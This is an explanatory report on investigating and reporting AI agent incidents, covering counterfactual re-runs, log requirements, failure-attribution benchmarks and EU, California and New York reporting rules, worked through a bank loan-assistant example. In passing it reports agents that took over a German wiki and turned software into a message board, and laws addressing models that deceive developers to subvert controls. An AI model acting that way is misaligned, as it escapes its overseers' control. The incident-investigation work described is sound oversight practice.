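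OpenAI's technical report shows that good records are of little use until someone acts on them. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that had turned the same software into a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI took the compromised software offline and preserved its storage, but the incident-response leaders still did not recognise the board's significance. OpenAI detected the July activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Many workloads had also used the same credential, so an access record with that credential would not show which agent had used it. The shared mail account in Zhao's case causes the same problem.

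### An exercise to run before any incident

Wijk and colleagues needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of records. A deployer can find such gaps earlier by staging an incident. Zhao outlines a test, not yet tried, in which someone plants violations, deletes records and signs the trimmed log again. The bank could run it like this:

1. One team puts 300 made-up applications through a copy of the assistant and keeps a sealed list of what happened.
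2. The same team plants faults: five refusals without a clerk's grant, 30 missing, invented or altered trace entries in a chain that it signs again, and one lost hour in the grant log.
3. A second team requests the records by the normal route, including the vendor's copies. The first delivery contains only a third of the traces, and nobody mentions this.
4. The second team reconstructs 60 randomly chosen applications, lists the faults it suspects and gives a verdict on each refusal.
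5. Both teams open the sealed list and compare.

| Task | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Notice the incomplete delivery | The team estimates the missing share before it draws any conclusions |
| Reconstruct 60 applications | Income, unit, model version, clerk and times are all correct, or marked "unknown" where the evidence is gone |
| Find the 30 faults in the trace | At least 29 found, with no false alarms |
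| Judge the refusals | All five violations found; "undecidable" for any refusal whose grant may have been in the lost hour |
| Get the vendor's copies | They arrive within five working days and match by call identifier |

Finding 29 of 30 faults is about the rate that Dai and colleagues achieved. If the team reconstructs all 60 applications correctly, the bank can be 95% confident that the team would fail on fewer than 5% of similar applications. The five-day limit is arbitrary, and the bank should set its own based on its shortest deadline for reporting an incident.

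If the team can't tell which clerk confirmed a draft, the log has to include the clerk's identifier, and more training probably won't help. The bank should also repeat the reconstruction with test applications that are almost six months old, because a vendor that keeps its copies for only 30 days would pass the first round but have no copies left for the second.

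## Tracing an outcome to the step that caused it

A team that passes this exercise can put every event before a refusal in order, but the order doesn't establish which one caused it. All 4,000 traces from the ten working days contain the wrong income, and in 3,820 of them the error didn't change the outcome. If the bank sent 980 refusals in that time, it would have sent 800 of them even with the correct income. An investigator who reads one of those 800 traces will find an obvious error and may well blame it for a refusal it didn't cause.

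In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to explanations of this kind because someone who only reads a finished run can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. They cite a study of 150 runs in which failures to verify a result were also common in successful runs.

The alternative is a counterfactual re-run. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a version in which the investigator replaces one step, keeps all the steps before it, and runs everything after it again. If the outcome changes, the replaced step mattered. For application 8841, the bank would change the file service's reply from 3,000 to 36,000 and let the assistant continue. The bank counted 180 wrongful refusals using re-runs like this.

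### A chain of four steps

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a re-run can end differently even if nobody changes anything. Mahale uses a small constructed chain to work out what this does to the results:

- Step 0 is a coin flip that gives 0 or 1. Nothing later depends on it.
- Step 1, a retrieval, is also a coin flip.
- Step 2 is another coin flip on which nothing depends.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the value of step 1 with 90% probability and reverses it otherwise. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and copies if the number is below 0.9.

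The outcome is half the value of step 1 plus half the value of step 3. In the run under investigation, the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. The random number for step 3 was 0.77.

To measure a step's effect, the investigator draws a new value for it many times, averages the resulting outcomes and subtracts the original outcome. The result depends on what happens to the later steps:

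- For the total effect with fresh randomness, all later steps run again with new random numbers.
- For the total effect with the original randomness, all later steps run again but reuse the random numbers of the original run.
- For the direct effect, all later steps keep their original values, and only the outcome changes.

| Step | Role | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
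|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When re-runs use fresh randomness, step 0 scores as high as the retrieval in step 1, although step 0 has no influence on the outcome. Re-running from step 0 also flips the coin for step 1 again, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two steps get the same score on every possible run of this chain, so more re-runs would not separate them.

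Reusing the original random numbers solves this. When step 0 changes, step 1 keeps its value, so the effect is zero. When step 1 changes, step 3 still copies it, because 0.77 is still below 0.9. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, averaging 0.5. To measure the direct effect of step 1, we hold step 3 at 1, so the outcome is 0.5 or 1 and averages 0.75. The other −0.25 of the retrieval's total effect therefore went through the tool call.

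### What a zero means

A step can still act on the outcome when its total effect is exactly zero. In one run in ten, the random number is 0.9 or higher and step 3 reverses the retrieval, so step 3 is 0 if step 1 is 1, and 1 if step 1 is 0. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the total effect of the retrieval is exactly zero with fresh or original randomness. Its direct effect is 0.25 in size, but the effect along a second path cancels it out.

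Exact cancellation requires the two paths to have equal weight, and Mahale found no exact zeros at five other weightings. Opposing paths are more plausible than exact cancellation. In a lending system, for example, a retrieved document might support approval and also cause a later check to raise a flag.

An effect of zero can also come from a step that involves no chance, because redrawing its value returns the old one every time. Mahale calls this "the absence of a measurement". The bank's file service always returns 3,000, so redrawing its reply would give an effect of zero even though that reply caused the refusal. The bank has to set the reply to 36,000 by hand. For any step that it does redraw, it should record how often the value changed.

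Knowing the direct effect would help the bank choose a repair. Income affects the draft both directly, because the assistant's model reads it in the file, and through the score. Suppose an engineer proposes to convert the figure only in the scoring request. The bank could re-run the 180 applications with each applicant's correct income (36,000, for example) in the file but with the original low score. If many drafts changed to approval, the model would be relying on the figure in the file, and the engineer's repair would be incomplete. The result would call for some caution, because a good income with a very poor score is an unusual combination and the model may respond to it unusually. In Mahale's chain, the corresponding combination would arise naturally only one time in ten.

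Even with perfect measurements, investigators can disagree about which step to name. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an open-source tool, measures effects with fresh randomness. Its rule, as Mahale reproduces it, names the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero. This rule picked the tool call in all 60 runs of the chain, but in 52 of them the retrieval had the largest effect with the original randomness. Both answers are defensible, because the outcome became settled at the tool call but the retrieval's own value made the difference. *CausalFlow* uses a broader rule, which counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed corrections to it would have turned failure into success. By that rule, the file service's reply, the scoring request, the draft and the clerk's click all caused the refusal of application 8841. The bank should therefore state its rule along with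 its answer.

Mahale's paper is a single-author preprint, and its tests cover only constructed chains and made-up probabilities. It also describes a planned experiment on a live regulated system, which was not run because no such system was available.

### What the log must hold for a re-run

The trace that the bank designed already contains much of what a re-run needs. The full list, adapted from Mahale, is longer:

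- the complete input and output of every step, including each tool's result and any outside data as they were at the time;
- the exact version of the model, the tools and the rule that turns a draft into a decision, as well as the software and type of chip that ran the model;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token;
- the random numbers, or the key from which the software derived them;
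- for each tool, whether it is safe to run again.

The random numbers are the item most likely to be missing. Many programs take them from one long sequence, so if the re-run makes one extra call, every later step gets a different number and the investigator unknowingly measures the effect with fresh randomness. Engineers can avoid this by deriving each random number from the run, the step and the re-run number. This takes no extra work if they plan for it, but they can't add it to old records. The vendor's computers draw the numbers for the loan assistant, so the bank would have to ask for this in the contract.

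Changing the income also changes the model's probabilities, so the same random number can select a different word. In a simulation with 32 possible words, in which 18% of the probability had shifted, the same number selected the same word only 41% of the time. A method that uses both the original and the changed probabilities raised this to 82%, but it requires the log to store the probabilities for every token. This takes more storage than anything else Mahale proposes to log. Estimates are still possible without it, but they are less precise.

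The scoring service may not be safe to run again because of the extra credit enquiries, so the bank should send re-runs to a test copy.

A saved copy of the system may look complete but lack part of its state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's test environment, in which tools failed at random, at 24 points. They then restored it and ran the same fixed script from each point. The five restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when 5% of tool calls failed, and at 20 when 20% failed. The saved copies did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, all 24 points matched. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the grade would have missed the problem. The bank should test its method by re-running some applications unchanged and comparing every step with the original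 log.

### Why the same request can give a different answer

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

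The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding from the left, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 both times, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A vendor's computers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order of the additions. The tiny differences occasionally change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

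Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. A vendor may not want to accept that slowdown, and the bank can't reconstruct how busy the vendor's computers were on 6 March.

The bank can still compare groups of re-runs. Suppose it runs application 8841 a hundred times with the value 3,000 and gets 96 refusals, then a hundred times with 36,000 and gets three. A difference that large can't come from rounding. If the counts were 52 and 48, the bank couldn't tell whether the value affected the outcome. Mahale wants investigators to measure how much unaltered re-runs differ and report no effect smaller than that.

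### Finding the step by reading the log

Re-runs take a lot of compute, so many researchers have tried to have a model read the log and name the faulty step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures for this task. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the method names the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, which is easier because one agent may act many times in a run.

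The benchmark Who&When started this line of work in 2025 with 184 failed runs of systems with several agents, some designed by people and some generated automatically. Reasoning models did badly at first, with accuracy "generally below 10%" according to *AgenTracer*. Results in 2026 are much better but still poor for an investigator:

| Method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
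| *FALAT*, best version | Who&When, generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT*, best version | Who&When, hand-designed systems | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Best entry in *CatchBench* | Who&When, generated systems (126 runs) | not reported | 45.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full log | TraceElephant (220 runs) | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full log and re-runs | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |

*FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps instead of reading the log from top to bottom. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods, including language models, on the same generated runs, where random guessing finds the right step 11.9% of the time. Two separate efforts both ended up near 45%, which suggests that this is roughly what log readers could do on these runs in mid-2026.

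Incomplete logs make it harder to find the step that caused a failure. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, even a developer couldn't reliably find the fault. They built TraceElephant, which includes full inputs, tool results and system descriptions. When they removed the inputs and descriptions, accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%. This is good evidence for logging what the model received as well as what it produced.

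Re-runs added only three percentage points in their test. This may understate what re-runs can do, because their method used them only to check steps it had already picked from the log. If the step that caused the outcome was not among those, re-running them would not have found it.

People also disagree about which agent and step caused a failure. When experts labelled the TraceElephant runs independently, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Both are below the 0.80 usually expected for firm conclusions, and the experts had to settle the unclear cases by discussion. Definitions of the cause differ too. Who&When defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which in the loan case is the file service's reply. Chen and colleagues blame a later step if it had the job of catching the error and missed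 it, which in the loan case would be the clerk's confirmation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the steps that several annotators named instead of choosing one.

Planting a fault in a run makes it certain which step is faulty. *Who&When Pro* repeats the start of a successful run exactly, then inserts one failure, and provides 12,326 failed runs made this way. However, planted faults can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to the fault itself. Zhao and colleagues planted some faults and found that a simple rule detected every one from a trace left by the editing.

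Models do better on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people sorted failures on a programming benchmark by whether the agent, a defective task or something else was at fault, with a kappa of 0.929. The best model, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. So the bank could reasonably let a model sort incidents or suggest possible causes, but it shouldn't rely on a model's reading to tell an applicant what caused a refusal.

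### Listing the possible causes

Investigators need a list of suspects that doesn't depend on what stands out in the log. Ezell and colleagues provide one, modelled on the methods that aviation investigators use for human error. It has three groups:

- System factors are the same in every use of the agent: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding.
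- Contextual factors belong to the particular use: the definition of the task, the tools and the information available.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act. They are closest to the incident and result from the other factors.

"Cognitive" here describes flaws that are visible in an agent's outputs. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

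In the loan case, the log rules out two of the cognitive errors. The model picked up the income correctly and sent a well-formed request, so it failed neither to observe nor to act. The other candidates need testing:

| Factor | Suspicion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | The software passed on an income without a unit | Re-run with a check that stops such records |
| System: prompt | The instructions didn't mention units | Add a sentence about units and re-run the 180 applications |
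| System: training | Training led the model to treat a bare income as yearly | Ask the vendor for its training documentation |
| Context: information | The reply contained no unit | Re-run with "euros per month" in the reply |
| Context: tools | The file service changed without notice | Read its change records |
| Cognitive: understanding | The model ignored a payslip that showed monthly pay | Compare drafts for files with and without a payslip |
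| Cognitive: decision | The model recommended refusal when it should have asked a clerk to check | Read the drafts for warnings |

Several of the suspected causes may be real, and each requires a different repair. Even if adding the unit to the reply prevents nearly all the refusals, the bank should still install the check, because the next unlabelled figure may come from another service. The suspicion about training is the hardest to settle. The bank can show that the model treats unlabelled incomes as yearly, but not which training data or method led to this, and the vendor may not know either.

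The framework has no obvious place for the clerk, because the cognitive errors it covers are the agent's. It also has no obvious place for the bank's failure to make the file service's engineers announce their changes. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation, and the bank should add both to its list. The bank can't test the clerk's part by re-running the decision, because the clerk now knows about the error. It could instead add this draft to the test drafts it gives other clerks.

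## Deciding what to report and designing the report

On the evening of 15 March 2028, the bank has a fairly good idea of what went wrong and has to decide whom to tell. The refused applicants need to know in any case. The law determines whether the bank must also report the event to an authority, and existing rules differ on whether an event is reportable before anyone has been harmed.

### Which events are reportable

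The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest definition of an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents its reporting format, which countries can adopt voluntarily. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, and breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental rights. Anyone may use the format to report an incident or a hazard.

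The EU AI Act makes only a "serious incident" reportable. Article 3(49) lists four kinds:

- (a) death or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

This list does not include near misses. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most powerful models, covers a narrower range of harms but includes one kind of event that need not hurt anybody. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a "critical safety incident" can be a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other three kinds require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The final version of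 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopted California's definition. An earlier version would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

| Rule | Includes near misses? | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD format | Yes, as hazards | Anyone, to whichever body adopts the format | None |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days after awareness |
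| AI Act, Article 55 | No | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| SB 53 | Only the deception described above | Frontier developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Large frontier developer, to a New York state office | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

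The AI Act's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The article also sets outer limits: two days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states), ten for a death and 15 for everything else. Summaries of the article tend to be incomplete. The one by Sidhu and colleagues omits widespread infringements, so a company that relied on it could miss its deadline by almost two weeks.

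Article 55 doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, model providers that sign the Code have two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights. Under California's SB 53, stolen weights count only if death or bodily injury results, so a theft could be reportable under the Code but not in California.

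### Whether the EU duty applies yet

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and did not reword or postpone Article 73. But like the right to an explanation, the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it probably binds nobody in practice until the first of the postponed classification rules start in December 2027.

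The guidance is also unfinished, although the Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission presented a draft and a draft form on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the drafts, and no final version seems to have followed. The bank shouldn't build its records around the draft form, because the fields may change before December 2027.

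Article 55 already applies, and OpenAI has reported under some part of the Act. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the event meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages hardly counts as serious harm to property. Hennis sells compliance training, but the text of Article 3(49) supports the doubt. OpenAI also told European regulators about the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers that attack reportable but warns that similar incidents in future may not be.

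### Four dates and one deadline

A deadline is only useful if everyone agrees when it starts. The data dictionary already distinguishes the dates of occurrence, detection, awareness and report. The two OpenAI cases show what happens when some of these dates are missing or disputed.

The wiki activity dates from the spring of 2026. According to Hennis, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. The public doesn't know who detected it or when. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the report arrived, and the confirmation in September shows only that it had arrived by then. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

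In the Hugging Face case, whether a report was late would depend on which date started the clock. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI detected it on 19 July. If the Code's five-day limit applied, it would have expired on 18 July when counted from the end of the attack, before OpenAI had detected anything, and on 24 July when counted from detection. Laws usually start the clock when the company becomes aware of the incident, because nobody can report what they don't know about, but this also gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report. A report should therefore contain all four dates, so that the authority can see a slow detection even when the company met its deadline.

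As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the Commission's form asks when an incident started, ended and was detected, but doesn't define these terms. "End" could mean the day engineers repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues' own template defines it as the day the system returned to normal and adds an automatic submission date. But the template has no field for the date of awareness, from which an authority would have to count the 15-day reporting deadline.

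### Is the loan error a serious incident?

Suppose the bank launched the assistant in January 2028, so the Act applies to it in full. The clerk's confirmation doesn't take the assistant outside the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't affect the classification and connected AI systems with a joint purpose are assessed as a whole. The Act's definition also covers harm that a system causes indirectly, such as when a clerk acts on the system's draft.

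Three of the four kinds of serious incident don't fit this case well. The bank has no evidence that a refusal seriously damaged anyone's health, and the incident didn't disrupt critical infrastructure. Applicants who are refused a loan lose an opportunity and perhaps money, but the refusal doesn't usually harm their property. Someone who lost the deposit on a flat might count that as harm to property, so the bank should ask the 180 applicants what they lost because of the refusal.

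That leaves kind (c), the infringement of an obligation that protects a fundamental right. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The bank treated monthly incomes as yearly ones for 4,000 people and refused 180 of them a loan as a result. On this reading, the bank has infringed such an obligation, and the incident is serious.

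The wording of (c) doesn't exclude trivial errors such as a misspelled street name, which is also inaccurate personal data, though nobody wants 15-day reports about them. Of the four kinds, only (c) has neither the word "serious" nor an outcome as grave as death. The Commission's final guidance should settle where the threshold lies, but wrongly refusing credit to 180 people is likely to be above it in any case.

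A lawyer for the bank could try two other ways out:

1. Article 73 begins with systems "placed on the Union market", and the bank built its assistant only for itself. But paragraph 9 speaks of systems "placed on the market or put into service", which suggests that lawmakers meant to include systems built for a company's own use. Article 26 also obliges deployers to inform the authorities of serious incidents, and the bank is a deployer too.
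2. Paragraph 9 relieves companies that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, and banks do have to report major computer failures under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. But this relief doesn't cover kind (c). The bank has to file the AI Act report and check separately whether DORA requires another one.

Neither argument is safe to rely on, so the bank should report the incident, normally to its financial supervisor. The bank became aware of the error on 15 March, so the 15 days end on 30 March. But if the 180 people live in several member states, the incident might be a widespread infringement, and the report would be due on 17 March. The bank should therefore sort the affected applicants by country on the first evening, before it works on the causes. This example assumes that they all live in one country.

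Even then, the bank should report before 30 March. By the evening of 15 March, it has seen incomes drop to a twelfth of their previous level overnight and has re-run some applications with corrected figures. That makes a causal link reasonably likely, so the report is due immediately, and the bank sends it on 16 March.

The provider should also report quickly because Article 73 forbids it to investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities. An engineer who repairs the income field on 15 March to see whether the refusals stop might break this rule. The bank can instead pause the assistant, save an exact copy of it and do its re-runs on a second copy.

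### What the forms ask

Several bodies have proposed reporting forms, which overlap on dates and types of harm but differ most on how to identify the system, how to describe the cause and whom to count as affected. The table draws on the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, except for the OECD row, which comes from Perset and colleagues, and the row on general-purpose models, which comes from act legal.

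| Form | System identity | Cause | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Name and version, optional | Tick boxes for the system's role; optional questions about training data and model | Groups such as consumers or workers; number optional |
| Commission, high-risk systems (draft) | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | What went wrong and the likely cause; the root cause later | Mainly users |
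| Commission, general-purpose models | The model involved | Chain of events first; root cause and the model's outputs later | The victim or affected group |
| CSET | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Detailed categories from the start | Affected people and organisations; whether the harm can be remedied, and how often it occurs |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Model name and version; optional details of the deployment | Suspected factors, ticked and described | Users and non-users, counted separately |

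Perset and colleagues started from 88 criteria in four existing frameworks and databases, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 to fill gaps. Of these 29, seven are mandatory: the title, a description, the system's relation to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. A short list makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, but someone could fill in all seven without naming the system or giving a date, which would make the report difficult to match with others of the same event. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more fields mandatory, and the date and the system's name would be good choices.

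Agarwal and Nene's schema for incident databases has 30 fields, about as many as the OECD's list, and covers severity, causes and harms. It is meant for people who compare incidents afterwards, but in the first week the bank's supervisor needs to know whether the harm is continuing.

**System identity.** The Commission's draft form would identify the loan assistant precisely, but the assistant's software, model and firmware were the same on 28 February and 1 March. The change was in the file service, which is not an AI system and has no entry in the EU database. For the same reason, it doesn't fit the criterion in the OECD's list for the interaction of several AI systems. The bank could enter the change in the template by Sidhu and colleagues, which has an optional field for interactions with "other AI or non-AI systems". That field should be compulsory for a system that depends on outside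 data.

Their template has its own weakness, because it requires every reporter to give the model's name and version. The refused applicant can't know that the bank used model m-0214. An applicant should be able to give the bank's name and the date of the refusal letter and leave the rest to the bank.

**Cause.** The OECD's options for the system's role include "contributing factor" and "human error", and one option combines "overreliance and intentional misuse". Reporters would tick the same box for a clerk who trusted the assistant's drafts too much and for someone who abused it on purpose, so a later count couldn't separate the two. The Commission's draft form avoids this by asking open questions. Sidhu and colleagues object that open questions without guidance can produce uninformative answers, such as "data problem". Their template combines tick boxes with a description, and has a separate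 field where the reporter should describe what the system visibly did without explaining it.

**Affected people.** The loan assistant's users are clerks, and none of them lost anything, so the bank could truthfully answer "none" to a question about affected users. Counting non-users separately, as Sidhu and colleagues do, would include the 180 applicants. The form should also ask how many people had wrong data but the same outcome, because the other 3,820 applicants might have been harmed in ways the bank hasn't noticed, for example if it passed a wrong income on to someone else.

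### What can wait

Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete first report and complete it later, but sets no deadline for the complete report. The Code of Practice has a full timetable. According to act legal, signatories file updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They must keep the documentation for at least five years.

The Code's first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The root cause and any related patterns from monitoring can come later. The provider has to record which items are missing. Sidhu and colleagues would ask for a little less at first: the system involved, how people were using it, the kind of harm and roughly how much occurred, and the cause the reporter suspects. They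 also want each report labelled as initial, follow-up or final, with an incident number that links them. Act legal noticed that the Commission's form for general-purpose models has no field for this, even though the same company has to submit the form repeatedly.

A useful test for including a question in a first report is whether the answer could change what the authority does this week. The supervisor needs to know whether the harm continues, roughly how many people it affects, in which countries, and whether other banks use the same file service. It can learn later why no engineer announced the change.

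The first report should list who holds which records and when each copy will be deleted, so that the supervisor can ask the holders to keep them. If the vendor deletes its records after 30 days, its copies from 1 March will be gone on 31 March, one day after the bank's outer deadline.

### The two reports

The bank's reports might look like this. The first leaves many questions unanswered, and the final one keeps the earlier estimates beside the corrected figures.

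| Field | First report, 16 March 2028 | Final report, 28 April 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 1 March, estimated from the drop in logged incomes | 1 March, known from the file service's change records |
| Detection | 15 March, about 09:00, estimated from a clerk's memory | Unchanged |
| Awareness | 15 March, 10:40, when the incident manager read the clerk's message | Unchanged |
| End | Assistant paused on 15 March; refusals not yet corrected | Assistant back in use on 22 March; last applicant corrected on 12 April |
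| System | Loan assistant, baseline 12, model m-0214 | Unchanged |
| Other systems involved | File service; its records may have changed | File service, file record 4: income changed from yearly to monthly without a new version number |
| What happened | The assistant recommended refusals based on incomes that were too low, and clerks confirmed them | Unchanged |
| People with wrong figures | 4,000 applicants, known | 4,000 |
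| People wrongly refused | About 176, estimated; probably between 105 and 250 | 180, known (first estimate: 176) |
| Countries | One, known | One |
| Harm | Refused credit; other losses unknown | Refused credit; 11 applicants had borrowed elsewhere at higher rates, and the bank compensated them |
| Cause | Suspected: a monthly income treated as yearly | Re-runs with the correct income reversed all 180 refusals. No check required a unit, nobody announced the change, and nobody compared incomes from day to day |
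| Still unknown | Whether other systems use the same records | Why the model weighed the income as it did in each draft |
| Records and expiry | Bank: deletion suspended. Vendor: 30 days, extension requested | Vendor's copies received on 24 March |
| Action | Assistant paused, exact copy saved, nothing altered | Records without a unit now stop the application; all 180 cases reopened |

The estimate of 176 comes from a sample. On the first evening, the bank re-ran 100 of its 980 refusals with corrected incomes, and 18 became approvals. Eighteen per cent of 980 is about 176, but with a sample of that size the true number could easily lie between 105 and 250. The supervisor learned within a day that the incident concerned one or two hundred people, rather than five or two thousand. An exact figure would have taken longer and wouldn't have changed what the supervisor did that week.

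The supervisor must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the first report. It must also notify the Commission immediately and, because the incident is of kind (c), inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. One of those bodies may ask whether the refusals disproportionately affected women or older applicants. The error treated everyone alike, but the people it pushed below the lending threshold may not have been representative of all applicants. The bank should check this before it is asked.

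### A report that leaves out the worst part

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

US rules required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, within a day and to update the report after ten days. Cruise's first report described how the other car had hit the woman and how the taxi had braked and then struck her, but not how it had then dragged her. The ten-day update left out the dragging too. Cruise employees had planned to show the authorities a video of the whole crash in meetings, without explaining it, but connection problems interrupted the playback in some of the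 meetings. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The following year, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with California's public utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties were small for a company of that size, and losing its permits cost it far more.

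The bank could write a report with the same fault: "On 1 March the file service changed the format of a field. The assistant continued to work without technical errors, and a clerk reviewed each decision." Both sentences are defensible, but neither mentions that the bank refused 180 people by mistake, so a supervisor who read only them would file the report without following up.

A form can make such omissions harder by requiring an account of everything that happened from the first abnormal event until the affected people were safe, instead of only a description of "the incident". The Cruise report stopped at the impact, but under that rule it would have had to cover the next few seconds. The form can also require the relevant part of the log as an attachment. Each new version of the report should mark what has changed, and the company should have to correct an incomplete statement as soon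 as it learns of the omission, without waiting for the next scheduled report.

None of this stops a company that is determined to hide something, so the authority needs a second source, as an auditor does. In the Cruise case, the second source was another agency that knew about the dragging. In the loan case, it could be complaints from refused applicants or the mailing firm's list of refusal letters.

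### How much should be mandatory?

Some researchers want mandatory reports of every incident, however minor, and of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues name CSET's Dixon and Frase among them. The main argument is that small harms can add up to a large one that no single report reveals. If another bank had caught the same change of unit in January 2028 before refusing anybody, Article 73 would not have required it to report the near miss, although a warning based on it could have spared 180 people.

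In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of such near misses.

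This is strong evidence for collecting near misses, but weaker evidence for making the reports compulsory. The aviation system is voluntary and confidential, and it is run by NASA rather than the FAA, which penalizes pilots. The FAA usually doesn't penalize a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake, so pilots gain by reporting. A bank that had to send its near misses to its own supervisor would have good reason to define them as narrowly as possible.

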